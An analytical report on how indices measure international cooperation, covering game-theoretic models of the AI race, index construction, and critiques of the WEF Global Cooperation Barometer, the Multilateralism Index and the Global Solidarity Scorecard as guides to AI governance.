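# Measuring international cooperation, and what the measures can say about governing AI

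## What it means to put a number on cooperation

Measures of international cooperation use numbers to describe how much states, and sometimes companies, work together. Some give a single yearly figure for the whole world. Others rate individual countries, treaties or firms, and a few rate shared problems by how hard they are to solve jointly. Most are indices, which combine several indicators into one number. An indicator is a single data series, such as aid spending or treaty ratifications, that stands for part of what the index is meant to measure.

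A policymaker might want such a number to help judge whether the world is cooperating enough to manage advanced AI. The question became concrete in September 2026, when the U.S. and China agreed to open regular talks on "super intelligence", the White House's current name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and will set up a channel for AI incidents. Within days, ABC News published an article whose headline was nearly the same question, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The analysts in that article saw a risk that both countries share, overshadowed by competition.

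A tally of international agreements on AI would have gone up that week. But the quoted wording commits both governments only to talk and to keep a line of communication open, not to slow development or allow inspections. Whether a higher tally means more cooperation depends on what counts as cooperation.

### Cooperation, harmony and contact

Cooperation means actors adjusting what they do, and giving something up, so that others benefit too. The idea of adjustment comes from the political scientist Robert Keohane, who separates harmony, discord and cooperation in *After Hegemony* (1984). In harmony, each state follows its own interest and the result happens to suit the others, so nobody needs to change anything. In discord, states' policies get in each other's way and nobody tries to fix it. Cooperation is "a reaction to conflict or potential conflict" in which governments change their policies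 until each regards the other's as a help to its own aims. Keohane's definition doesn't require actors to give anything up. The definition here does, so that gestures that require no sacrifice aren't counted.

On this view, two rivals who haggle bitterly over missile inspections may be cooperating far more than two friendly states with nothing in dispute. Keohane also counts adjustments that a dominant state obtains through threats as cooperation.

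Keohane uses trade to show how easily the categories blur. Imports may rise because shipping got cheaper, in which case firms are in contact across a border but no government has given anything up. They may also rise because governments negotiated a tariff cut against the wishes of their own manufacturers. Keohane points out that even where every country would gain from open trade, discord tends to come first, because industries that lose to foreign competitors ask for protection, which moves the burden abroad. The amount of trade therefore doesn't show whether governments had to reach a difficult bargain to get it.

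Research on AI also sometimes confuses contact with cooperation. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues describe a survey that found 45 projects trying to build AI with general abilities. Many were linked through deliberate collaboration or merely through shared team members, which they take to suggest a "relatively cooperative" field. Sharing staff is a form of contact that may make cooperation easier later, but it doesn't mean that any project held something back for another's sake.

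Coordination is narrower than cooperation. Two friends may prefer different coffee shops but would both rather sit together than apart. They only need to agree on one, and then neither has a reason to go elsewhere. The political scientist Arthur Stein observes in *Coordination and collaboration* that conventions are enough for such problems because the solution is self-enforcing. When each side is tempted to break the deal, states need more formal arrangements, which he calls collaboration.

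The usual term for either kind of problem is "coordination failure", an outcome that every actor likes less than one they could have reached by acting together. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) applies the term to cases in which choices that are rational for each actor together harm them all.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of how coordination fails. Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back from a dangerous AI project (cooperate) or push ahead with it (defect). The numbers below rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each pair.

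| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pushes ahead | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance game | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A pushes ahead | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by pushing ahead whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B pushes ahead. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. In the assurance game, A does best by making the same choice as B. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies both games to states and illustrates the second with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will all eat venison, but a hunter who suspects that a neighbour is about to chase a rabbit will chase one himself.

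The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In both, each state gets its second-worst result when both push ahead. If they do, an observer who recorded only behaviour would give the two situations the same low score for cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, or assurance game, call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, reassurance achieves nothing, because A gains by pushing ahead even if it is certain that B will hold back. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of repeated meetings, which Jervis says makes the problem resemble the stag hunt. In the assurance game, doubt alone can keep cooperation low, and evidence about the other side's intentions may be enough to raise it. The stakes still matter, since a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase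 the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. A state can work out from its payoffs how much trust it needs before holding back makes sense.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race, the competition to develop advanced AI first. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is an assurance game. Racing risks war, loss of control over the technology and the collapse of checks on power at home, so a state would abstain if it believed the other would too. The choice depends heavily on that belief. In their example, a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it abstains, will go ahead if it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Dasdan sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, provided that pushing ahead is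 in fact the better choice whatever the others do.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive both games from one model. They set the value of winning safely at 1, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary the severity of that catastrophe. When governments judge the severity to be low, the only stable outcome is a race. At higher severity an assurance game can appear, and at very high severity each state prefers to pause whatever its rival does. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races. These outcomes depend on the severity governments perceive, which nobody observes directly. A week before the summit, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) noted that each country saw the other as the problem. A government could sincerely say this in either game.

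Some scholars distrust this exercise. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether there are two racers, since only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race. A few researchers have still tried to build scores from the payoffs, but most measures start from something easier to observe.

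### What to measure, and at which stage

A number can describe the world, a country, a pair of states, an agreement, a company, or the problem they all face. The choice matters a good deal for AI. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because they argue that computing power and talent are immensely concentrated. If they are right, a world average that counts every country equally could improve in a year when relations between the two most important states collapsed.

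Cooperation can also be measured at different stages. Attitudes come first. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Next come promises, such as the September statements, and then actions, which would be officials using the incident channel or a laboratory delaying a training run because a foreign government asked. Results come last. They are what the policymaker cares about, but the result is often that an accident does not happen, which may be due to luck.

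Many scores cover only the early stages of this sequence. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) records whether countries have frameworks, government initiatives and civil society activity on AI. As its methodology states, it does not assess whether these achieve their aims. Other indices combine stages. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. Spending is an input to innovation, as a summit is to cooperation, and a country that spends heavily but invents nothing should not score well on innovation.

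### How an index works

The first step is choosing the indicators, and the OECD warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." People who build a measure should start from the concept they want to capture, but they often use what governments already publish.

The chosen series come in different units, so they need normalisation, which means putting them on one scale. One method sets a base year to 100 and divides each later value by the base value: if joint research projects rise from 400 to 440, the indicator goes from 100 to 110. The starting year then colours everything. A travel index that began in 2020, with much of the world's air traffic on the ground, would show a splendid recovery and little else. The other common method, min-max, places each value between the lowest and the highest on record:

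score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On a scale where the group's lowest count is 0 and its highest is 1, a country with 45 treaty ratifications scores 0.5 if the group ranges from 20 to 70. If a country with 120 ratifications joins the group, the first country's score drops to 0.25, even though it still has 45 ratifications.

Neither method shows how much cooperation is enough. An index needs a reference point from outside the data to show that. The OECD, for instance, suggests measuring how far countries are from a target, and gives the Kyoto Protocol's emission cuts as an example.

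The next step is to weight the indicators. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. Weights can also go unnoticed. If an index has two indicators on trade and six on peace, and all eight count equally, peace makes up three-quarters of the total. If two indicators nearly always move together, the index may count one thing twice.

Last, the builder averages the indicators. An index of scientific and military cooperation might have two, both at 100 in the base year. Suppose that a year later jointly written research papers are up 10%, to 110, and on-site arms inspections are down 10%, to 90. With equal weights the average is still 100, and a reader who sees only that figure will conclude that nothing happened. The average would also be 100 if papers had risen by half and inspections had fallen by half.

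Changing the weights changes whether measured cooperation rises or falls. The last column gives the geometric average, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, whereas the ordinary average adds the weighted scores.

| Weight on papers | Weight on inspections | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 100.0 | 99.5 |
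| 60% | 40% | 102.0 | 101.5 |

If *w* is the weight on papers, the ordinary average changes by 20*w* − 10 points, so it rises when *w* is above one half and falls when it is below. The facts about the year are the same in every row. Someone who fears a surprise attack will care more about inspections than papers, but someone who runs a university may not. The geometric average penalises the weak indicator more, so it falls slightly even with equal weights, but it still allows a gain in one indicator to make up for a loss in another. If no number of joint papers could make up for the loss of inspections, the OECD advises against both averages and recommends a method that rules out such compensation.

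Careful builders rerun their index with other weights and methods and publish the range of results. A country's score is robust if its rank stays about the same throughout, but a robust score can still fail to measure cooperation.

### Whether the number measures cooperation

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. The usual way to test it is to work out what else should be true if the measure is sound, then check whether it is. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sets out an index of how far AI providers let outsiders take part in their decisions, proposes checks of this kind. Its transparency scores should correlate with other assessments of transparency, though not perfectly, since the index would then be redundant. Its accountability scores should correspond to whether a provider has audits and disclosure programmes. These checks are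 sensible, but if the outside assessments draw on the same company documents as the index, the two can agree closely and both be wrong about what the company does.

A cooperation index should fall when a major power leaves an arms treaty, and should not rise just because higher oil prices have increased the dollar value of trade. Keohane had a more basic doubt. He decided against coding individual acts by how cooperative they were, because an act can lose its meaning when separated from the expectations and institutions around it. For example, a data set that counts visits by inspectors will record each one as a 1, though a visit may be routine between two allies and a breakthrough between two enemies.

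A measure also tends to become less valid once it is used as a target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about the statistics that central banks were trying to steer by. Suppose that the number of AI agreements a government signs tracks its willingness to cooperate fairly closely when nobody is judged by that number. Once ministers have to answer for their country's ranking, the easiest way to raise it is to sign more agreements that require less. The Global Index on Responsible AI relies on public evidence that its researchers can verify. This is a strength in a data set, but it also means that a government can improve its score by publishing a strategy, whether or not any laboratory in the country changes its plans as a result.

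## The Global Cooperation Barometer of the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum publishes a score for global cooperation, which it produces with the consulting firm McKinsey. The score leaves out promises on paper, so a government can't raise it just by publishing a strategy. The third edition, *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (January 2026), reported that cooperation was holding steady, but 85% of the experts who answered its survey thought cooperation had got worse.

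### How the Forum makes the score

The Barometer combines 41 indicators, grouped into five pillars. Some record actions, such as sending aid or peacekeepers, and others record outcomes, such as life expectancy, which the Forum treats as a sign of whether cooperation is making progress.

| Pillar | Actions | Outcomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and capital | 7 | 3 | goods trade, foreign aid, migrant workers |
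| Innovation and technology | 6 | 3 | data flows, foreign students, battery prices |
| Climate and natural capital | 5 | 3 | climate finance, protected seas, emissions |
| Health and wellness | 4 | 4 | health aid, life expectancy |
| Peace and security | 3 | 3 | peacekeeping missions, displaced people |

The actions are meant to measure cooperation that has actually taken place. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, and in October 65 states met to sign a convention against cybercrime. The Forum discusses both, but neither enters the score. A treaty counts only if it changes something else on the list, such as health aid. The list makes at least one exception to this rule by including the number of UN Security Council resolutions per conflict, since a resolution is also a written text. Some scores built on United Nations data count treaty ratifications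 directly.

The Forum's barometer covers 2012 to 2024 and sets each indicator to 1 in 2020. It inverts some indicators, so that a fall in emissions or in deaths from conflict raises the score. It also divides flows of money by world GDP, and migration by world population, so that growth alone doesn't look like cooperation. The goods trade indicator fell slightly in 2024, even though the volume of trade grew, because the world economy grew faster.

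The choice of 2020 as the base year affects the index more than the Forum acknowledges. The first edition, *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024), claims that this base year shows the trends before and after the pandemic without distorting them. But 2020 was an unusual year, in which services trade fell from 13.7% of world GDP to 11.8% as travel collapsed, while health aid rose by 40%. Using it as the base therefore magnifies changes in services trade and shrinks changes in health aid. An index of just these two series would rise by 7% between 2019 and 2020 with 2020 as the base, but by 13% with 2019 as the base.

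Every pillar has the same weight in the total. Within each pillar, the Forum averages the action metrics with equal weights and does the same for the outcome metrics. It then describes the pillar's score as "an average of the action and outcome metrics", which could mean the average of those two figures or of all the metrics at once. In the innovation pillar, battery prices would count twice as much as data flows under the first reading and just as much under the second.

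For about a dozen of the 41 indicators, the Forum also filled gaps in the 2024 data with extrapolations, forecasts or earlier values. This matters most for the climate pillar, where the Forum assumed that climate finance kept growing in 2024 at its average rate for 2013 to 2023, then listed finance among the pillar's largest increases. The climate finance figures also include money that countries spend at home.

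### A flat total

The overall score for 2024 was largely unchanged. Innovation and technology rose by about 3%, climate also rose, trade and health were roughly flat, and peace and security fell. The World Economic Forum writes in its summary that every peace and security indicator was below its pre-pandemic level, but in the pillar's chapter it writes "almost every". By the end of 2024, peacekeeping activity, multilateral resolutions and health aid were each more than 20% below their 2019 levels.

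The indicators for peacekeeping and resolutions fell partly because the Forum divides both by the number of conflicts, so they drop when conflicts increase, even if the UN does as much as before. The Security Council passed 46 resolutions in 2024, a fairly small drop from 50 the year before. The number of conflicts is also a separate indicator, so it affects three of the pillar's six. Other figures do show a real decline, such as the fall of more than 40% in personnel in multilateral peace operations between 2015 and 2024.

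The Forum attributes the steady total to a shift in cooperation from global institutions to smaller coalitions. Its examples include a trade and investment partnership that 14 small and medium-sized economies launched in September 2025, and a scheme for trading electricity between Laos, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. It also notes that growth has continued in data flows, services trade and some capital flows, where small groups can work together without the rest of the world.

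These examples are real, but none of the 41 indicators records who belongs to a coalition. Services trade may grow because a few governments have agreed on common rules, or because companies are selling more software. The best evidence for the shift comes from separate McKinsey research, which found that the political distance between trading partners fell by about 7% for goods trade between 2017 and 2024. American imports from China dropped by about 20% in the first seven months of 2025, while imports from friendlier countries in Europe and Asia rose. If the gains match the losses, an indicator based on world totals doesn't change. Who is cooperating matters for AI, because closer ties among America's allies are no substitute for an agreement between the United States and China.

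The Forum picks out five indicators to show how global institutions are faring: foreign aid, health aid, countries' capacity to meet international health rules, resolutions per conflict, and peacekeeping missions per conflict. Aid and peacekeeping are closer to cooperation in the strict sense than most of the other indicators, because they cost governments something. Foreign aid fell by 10.8% in 2024. The five indicators together make up only 13% or 14% of the overall score, so even if all of them fell by a fifth, the score would fall by less than 3%.

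Much of the rest may be closer to what Keohane calls harmony. The Forum observes that cooperation is highest where countries have clear national interests, often economic ones. For example, people in Pakistan have imported cheap solar panels to get more electricity. This trade helps the climate and raises the score, but neither Pakistan nor the exporting country has to adjust its policy for the other's sake.

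### Whether life expectancy belongs in the index

Outcomes make up between 40% and 50% of the overall score, depending on how the Forum averages them. The case for including them is that cooperation is supposed to achieve something. An index of aid spending alone would give a donor credit for funding clinics even if they cured nobody. The Forum also argues that some outcomes reflect joint work across many countries. Its example in the 2024 edition is the lithium-ion battery, whose price fell by 80% between 2012 and 2020. Scientists in the United States and Japan did basic research, Australia and Chile supplied raw materials, and China made most of the batteries.

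But the price would also fall if one country took over the whole supply chain and ran it more cheaply. The Forum acknowledges that factors beyond cooperation typically influence outcomes, and these factors had large effects on its health and climate data. According to the first edition, health aid surged and cross-border pharmaceutical research nearly doubled in 2020. The pandemic still cut life expectancy from 72.8 years in 2019 to 71.0 in 2021. Greenhouse gas emissions dropped by 3.5% in 2020 because economies had shut down, and the index counted this as climate cooperation because it treats lower emissions as more cooperation.

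In 2024 the opposite happened in health. Aid fell by 6%, to $50 billion, but the pillar held steady because life expectancy, child mortality, maternal mortality and the overall burden of disease all improved. The World Economic Forum warns that health outcomes often lag well behind their causes, and that the latest gains may be a rebound from the pandemic or the result of earlier cooperation. If so, the steady average obscures a risk, because today's cuts could take years to affect mortality. The Forum already calculates separate averages for actions and outcomes, but its chart for each pillar plots a single combined line. Plotting both averages would let readers see when they diverge.

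### The experts' view

In September 2025 the Forum polled current and recent members of its Global Future Councils, a network of experts, and used 171 of the 224 responses. Of these respondents, 85% described 2025 as less cooperative or much less cooperative than 2024, and 87% said the same of cooperation in innovation and technology. McKinsey separately asked 799 executives in 81 economies how changes in cooperation had affected their ability to do business, and 57% did not think overall conditions had got worse.

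The table sets both surveys beside the index. The survey figures are the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones.

| Pillar | Index, 2023 to 2024 | Experts, 2024 to 2025 | Executives, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and capital | flat | −75 | −30 |
| Innovation and technology | up | −79 | −11 |
| Climate and natural capital | up | −44 | −12 |
| Health and wellness | flat | −62 | −8 |
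| Peace and security | down | −30 | −30 |

The experts were most pessimistic about innovation and technology, which had risen in the index, and least pessimistic about peace and security, which had fallen. Their views do not strictly contradict the index, because the two cover different years and the index stops at 2024, before the American tariff announcements of 2025 and the deepest cuts to aid.

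The Forum's partial data for 2025 allow a rough test of how much the later year explains. The OECD expected foreign aid to fall by between 9% and 17%. Health aid was heading for a drop of $11 billion, or 22%. New study visas in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were down 16% in the first quarter. Suppose that all three indicators fell by the largest of these amounts and nothing else changed. Using the higher of the possible weights for each, and treating each as if it stood at 1 in 2024, the effect on the overall score would be:

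- foreign aid: 17% × 0.020 = 0.34%
- health aid: 22% × 0.025 = 0.55%
- foreign students: 16% × 0.022 = 0.36%

The total is a loss of about 1.2%. Migration also fell steeply, with net inflows to the United States down an estimated 65%, but the index changes slowly because it counts all migrant workers, not just new arrivals. Services trade and trade in low-carbon goods were still growing, which would offset some of the loss. The later year therefore explains part of the experts' pessimism, but the index would probably have moved very little in 2025 too. The next edition, due in January 2027 if the Forum keeps to its schedule, should include the full 2025 data.

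The gap probably has more to do with what each method measures. The figure of 85% is the share of experts who saw a decline of any size, so it would have been 100% if all of them had seen a slight one. The experts may also have been thinking of things that the index leaves out, such as tariffs and export controls. The Forum suggests that tighter controls on advanced technology, especially between the United States and China, may explain the experts' pessimism about innovation. The survey was new, so there is no earlier round to show whether the same people would have called 2024 a flat year or would report a decline every year.

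The survey offers some support for the idea that cooperation is moving to smaller groups. Balestrin and Margolis (2025) reported in *Regional cooperation in better state than global cooperation, experts say* that 52% of respondents thought cooperation within regions had stayed the same or improved. This result measures respondents' opinions about regions, not what coalitions have done, but it addresses the claim more directly than any of the 41 indicators.

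### Earlier editions and criticism

The Forum's description of cooperation has changed more between editions than its score has. In the first edition, which had 42 indicators and data up to 2022, the Forum put cooperation 2% below its 2020 level and warned that cooperation might be going into reverse. The second edition, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2025* (2025), reported that cooperation had "flatlined" for three years, mainly because peace and security had deteriorated. That edition had 41 indicators because the Forum dropped a biodiversity index that had no recent update. By 2026 the score was still almost flat, but the Forum emphasized resilience and new coalitions.

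The 2026 edition improves the indicator for cross-border research, which now measures research funded by foreign sources. The first two editions used total research spending instead, because data on cross-border research were scarce. A country that spent more on its own AI laboratories could therefore have raised the score for international cooperation.

Little independent criticism of the Barometer has appeared. The bluntest comment came from Bob Sternfels, McKinsey's global managing partner, when he presented the 2025 edition at Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Cooperation in a Divided World / DAVOS 2025* (2025), he called the chart of the overall score "very misleading" because the average hides the trends beneath it. He also recalled that cooperation had no common definition when the project began. He went on to look at the pillars one by one, which solves the first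 problem but not the second, because a pillar can also include many things that aren't cooperation.

*Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) instead scores relations between countries directly, using a long record of cooperative and hostile events. It examines trade flows separately rather than counting them as cooperation. The average score rises from 2.02 in the 1950s to 3.76 in the 2010s, then slips to 3.62 in the early 2020s. This recent decline is modest, while the Barometer is flat, but the two measures cover different periods and use different scales. Event counts are also hard to interpret. The number of recorded events in recent decades has probably grown partly because news coverage is denser, and much of the growth is in verbal cooperation, which may require no sacrifice from a government.

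### How an AI race can raise the score

AI affects the Barometer mainly through the innovation and technology pillar, which has nine indicators.

| Indicator | Kind | How the Forum counts it |
|---|---|---|
| International students | action | relative to population, in 11 destination countries |
| Cross-border data flows | action | share of internet traffic |
| Trade in IT services | action | share of GDP |
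| Trade in IT goods | action | share of GDP |
| Cross-border research | action | research with foreign funding, as a share of GDP |
| Cross-border patents | action | share of all patent applications |
| Internet users | outcome | individuals online |
| Lithium-ion battery price | outcome | a fall raises the score |
| Productivity growth | outcome | growth in output beyond what extra inputs explain |

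None of these indicators records whether governments have agreed on safety standards for AI, inspected each other's systems or shared reports of accidents. Indices of AI policy cover some of these topics. The closest the Barometer's three editions come is a figure on joint American and Chinese AI publications, which the World Economic Forum quotes in the text of the first edition but did not make an indicator. These publications roughly quadrupled after 2010, but grew by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021.

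Several of the nine do respond to an AI race. A country that wants to get ahead needs data centres, and whoever builds them usually has to import chips and servers, which adds to trade in IT goods. If the owner rents computing power to customers abroad, data flows and trade in IT services also rise. If the owner is foreign, its investment adds to the stock of foreign investment, an indicator in the trade and capital pillar.

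The World Economic Forum describes the same mechanism, linking the recovery of IT goods trade in 2024 to countries' investment in AI. It writes that in 2025 "the AI race led to even more increases in cross-border activity". Companies announced about $370 billion of new foreign investment in data centres that year, up from about $190 billion in 2024, and the Forum expects trade in chips and other equipment to follow. If trade in IT goods rose by 20% relative to GDP and nothing else changed, the pillar would gain about 2%. The overall score would gain less than half a percent, which is still noticeable in an index that has hardly moved in years.

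One reason to count this trade is that chips cross borders only if governments let them, so a rising total shows that some borders are still open. But the total is a poor measure of relations between the main rivals. If Washington blocks a shipment to China and the chips go to the Gulf instead, world trade in IT goods stays the same. *The New Architecture of Global Cooperation* (2026), an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, drew on the Barometer and concluded that large cross-border investments in AI help make technology cooperation possible. That may be true of some of the investment, but part of it funds the AI race.

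In the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum warned that an "AI arms race" would make it harder to develop safeguards, and welcomed an agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. That agreement did not affect the score, and neither will the dialogue that the two countries announced in September 2026, unless it changes one of the flows the barometer measures. If the United States and China went much further, agreed to slow the building of the most powerful AI systems, and kept their word, the agreement itself would still not count. Imports of chips and servers would probably fall, and the score for the innovation pillar would fall with them.

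## Three scores of the United Nations system

The Barometer leaves out treaties and nearly all votes, but other researchers have built scores around them to assess how well the United Nations is working. The Multilateralism Index rates the whole system of UN bodies and agreements. The Global Solidarity Scorecard combines UN decisions with opinion polls and world statistics. The Index of Countries' Support for UN-Based Multilateralism, or UN-Mi, ranks the UN's 193 member states.

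### The Multilateralism Index

Two think tanks, the International Peace Institute in New York and the Institute for Economics and Peace in Sydney, launched the Multilateralism Index in September 2022. Their pilot edition used 65 indicators and compared 2020 with 2010. The second edition, *Multilateralism Index 2024* (Trithart 2024), used 45 indicators and compared 2023 with 2013.

Multilateralism here means coordination among three or more states on the basis of general principles, so a bargain between two states, such as one between the United States and China over AI, does not count. The index covers peace and security, human rights, climate action, public health and trade. Each domain has nine indicators in three groups.

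| Group | Indicators per domain | Peace and security | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 3 | disarmament treaties, money for peacebuilding, countries sending peacekeepers | membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), money for the UN's trade body, trade complaints |
| Performance | 4 | vetoes, Security Council resolutions, lasting peace agreements, conflicts | poverty, tariffs, policies that ease trade, trade as a share of GDP |
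| Inclusivity | 2 | meetings with civil society, women among peacekeepers | accredited non-governmental organisations, women on the WTO's staff |

Every indicator runs from 0 to 100. If an indicator has a natural limit, such as every UN member having ratified every treaty on the list, 100 represents that limit. Otherwise, 100 usually represents the best year on record. Simple averages give each domain separate scores for participation, performance and inclusivity.

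The treaty indicators weight each country by its power, which is measured by its military spending, number of soldiers, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. If a country with a fifth of the world's power leaves a treaty, the score for that treaty drops by 20 points, while a small island's exit barely changes it. This weighting suits issues that a few large states dominate, such as AI. But the power data end in 2016 and don't include computing capacity.

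Participation rose in every domain except trade, and 11 of its 15 indicators improved. Performance declined in every domain according to the main text, but in "most of the domains" according to the executive summary. It fell most in peace and security. Inclusivity rose in every domain, mainly because more non-governmental organisations registered with UN bodies and women held more of the posts. Both changes may be welcome, but neither requires one state to adjust its policy for another.

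Trithart warns against reading the rise in participation as a rise in commitment. States can stay in UN bodies to fight over them, and he sees a shift "from cooperation toward contestation". Treaties and voluntary payments make up two-thirds of the participation indicators, but a state can ratify a treaty and ignore it, and donors increasingly earmark their payments, so that they rather than the UN decide how to spend the money. Contributions to the UN's Peacebuilding Fund nearly quadrupled in the decade, yet three donors supply more than half of the total. The index omits the dues that every member owes because the amounts barely changed, even though members increasingly pay them late or only in part.

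The peacekeeping indicator counts the countries that send troops or police, not the people they send. The Security Council has not created a new UN peacekeeping operation since 2014, several large missions have closed or are leaving, and fewer peacekeepers are in the field. But the number of contributing countries has held roughly steady.

A government that thinks another has broken WTO rules begins by requesting consultations. Each request raises the participation score, even though it starts a dispute. This is reasonable because a government that takes its complaint to a common court accepts that it may lose. Requests began to fall in 2019, when the United States was blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which soon could no longer function. There were only six requests in 2023, and some states, including the United States and China, had turned to retaliation outside the WTO.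 But the score would also drop if requests fell because governments had less to complain about.

The performance score combines what UN bodies do with how the world is faring. Security Council members cast 17 vetoes between 2020 and 2023, compared with 40 in the 2010s and 9 in the 1990s. This is fairly direct evidence of deadlock, although the count omits drafts that sponsors abandon because they expect a veto. The score also includes life expectancy, poverty and carbon dioxide emissions, which raise the same difficulty as the outcomes in the Barometer. Trithart accepts that many of these results depend on what governments do at home.

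The published scoring rules appear to reverse at least one measure in the human rights domain. A year in which no country has a standing invitation for visits by UN human rights experts scores 100, and a year in which every country has one scores 0. The error is presumably in the table and not in the calculation, but it matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the scores.

### The Global Solidarity Scorecard

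Global Nation, a London think tank that campaigns for international cooperation, has published a yearly score for the whole world since 2023. It borrows a definition from social psychology, in which a cooperator gives up something to provide others with a larger benefit. This is close to this report's definition, which also requires a sacrifice. But the 11 indicators in its *Global Solidarity Scorecard Methodology Note* (2025) are much broader than this definition.

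| Driver | Indicator | Scores 0 | Scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | people who feel more like world citizens than national ones | 16% | 66% |
| Identities | people who want their taxes to go towards global problems | 16% | 66% |
| Identities | people who want international bodies to enforce some solutions | 16% | 66% |
| Institutions | aid through multilateral bodies, as a share of donors' income | 0.06% | 0.18% |
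| Institutions | UN decisions without a vote or veto | near the worst year in two decades | near the best year in two decades |
| Institutions | women's share of seats in parliaments | 20% | 40% |
| Institutions | exports as a share of world GDP | 22% | 34% |
| Impacts | infants with three doses of a basic vaccine | 75% | 95% |
| Impacts | yearly change in carbon dioxide emissions | +1 billion tonnes | −3 billion tonnes |
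| Impacts | deaths in conflict per 100,000 people | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| Impacts | growth per person in the poorest countries minus growth in rich ones | −2 points | +10 points |

The scorecard multiplies the min-max formula by 100 and uses the bounds in the table instead of the lowest and highest values on record. In 2025, 35% of people agreed that their taxes should go towards solving global problems, which gives a score of (35 − 16) / (66 − 16) × 100 = 38. In 2026 the share was 42%, which gives a score of 52. The bounds are 50 percentage points apart, so each percentage point in the poll becomes two points in the score.

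Global Nation set most of the bounds by judging what would count as failure and success, after looking at past values and at what the world needs. The scorecard therefore has an outside reference point, which many indices lack, but its scores depend heavily on where the bounds are set. In 2022, multilateral aid reached 0.0996% of donors' income, its highest share since 2000, yet this scores only 33. In the Multilateralism Index, a record year for money scores 100.

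Each driver makes up a third of the total. Three poll questions measure identities, each with a weight of one-ninth, and four indicators measure each of the other two drivers, each with a weight of one-twelfth. The total was 36 in Global Nation's *Global Solidarity Report 2024* (2024) and 33 in *Global Solidarity Report 2025* (Hope and Damluji, 2025), which found that all three drivers had weakened. Both totals are in the range from 25 to 49, which Global Nation calls the "danger zone".

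A change of three points is small for a score built this way. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by 1.94 billion tonnes in 2020, during the lockdowns, and rose by 2.19 billion the year after. With the bounds above, the fall scores 74 and the rise scores −30. Global Nation allows scores below zero, as it did for conflict deaths in 2022. If it treats emissions the same way, the rebound alone would have taken almost nine points off the total.

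Hope and Damluji also extend the total back to 2010 and describe a long decline. Global Nation's own polls began only in 2023, so they assume that the identities score was 57 in every year from 2010 to 2022, because the results of similar surveys had hardly changed. A third of the total is therefore constant for those 13 years, and any decline in that period comes only from the other eight indicators.

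### More public support, fewer agreed resolutions

The 2025 report describes a cycle in which public attitudes, institutions and results strengthen or weaken one another. In 2026 the three diverged. The percentages below are the shares of people who agreed with each statement, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the scorecard's formula.

| Statement | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 |
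|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel more a world citizen than a national one | 35% | 33% | 39% | 34 | 46 |
| My taxes should go towards global problems | 38% | 35% | 42% | 38 | 52 |
| International bodies should be able to enforce some solutions | 61% | 57% | 64% | 82 | 96 |

The average of the three scores rose from 51 to 65, which alone would have raised the total from 33 to about 37. The summary of Global Nation's *Global Solidarity Report 2026* (2026) gives no total for the year, and it reports steep declines elsewhere. The UN General Assembly agreed only 40% of its resolutions by consensus in 2025–26, down from 69% the year before. The share has usually been 70–80% in recent history, and 40% is comparable to some of the worst years of the Cold War. Organised violence killed about 245,000 people in 2025.

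The 40% figure covers only the General Assembly. The scorecard's indicator, which was 78% in 2024, averages the Assembly with the Security Council, where most resolutions are not vetoed. Comparing the two figures would therefore exaggerate the fall.

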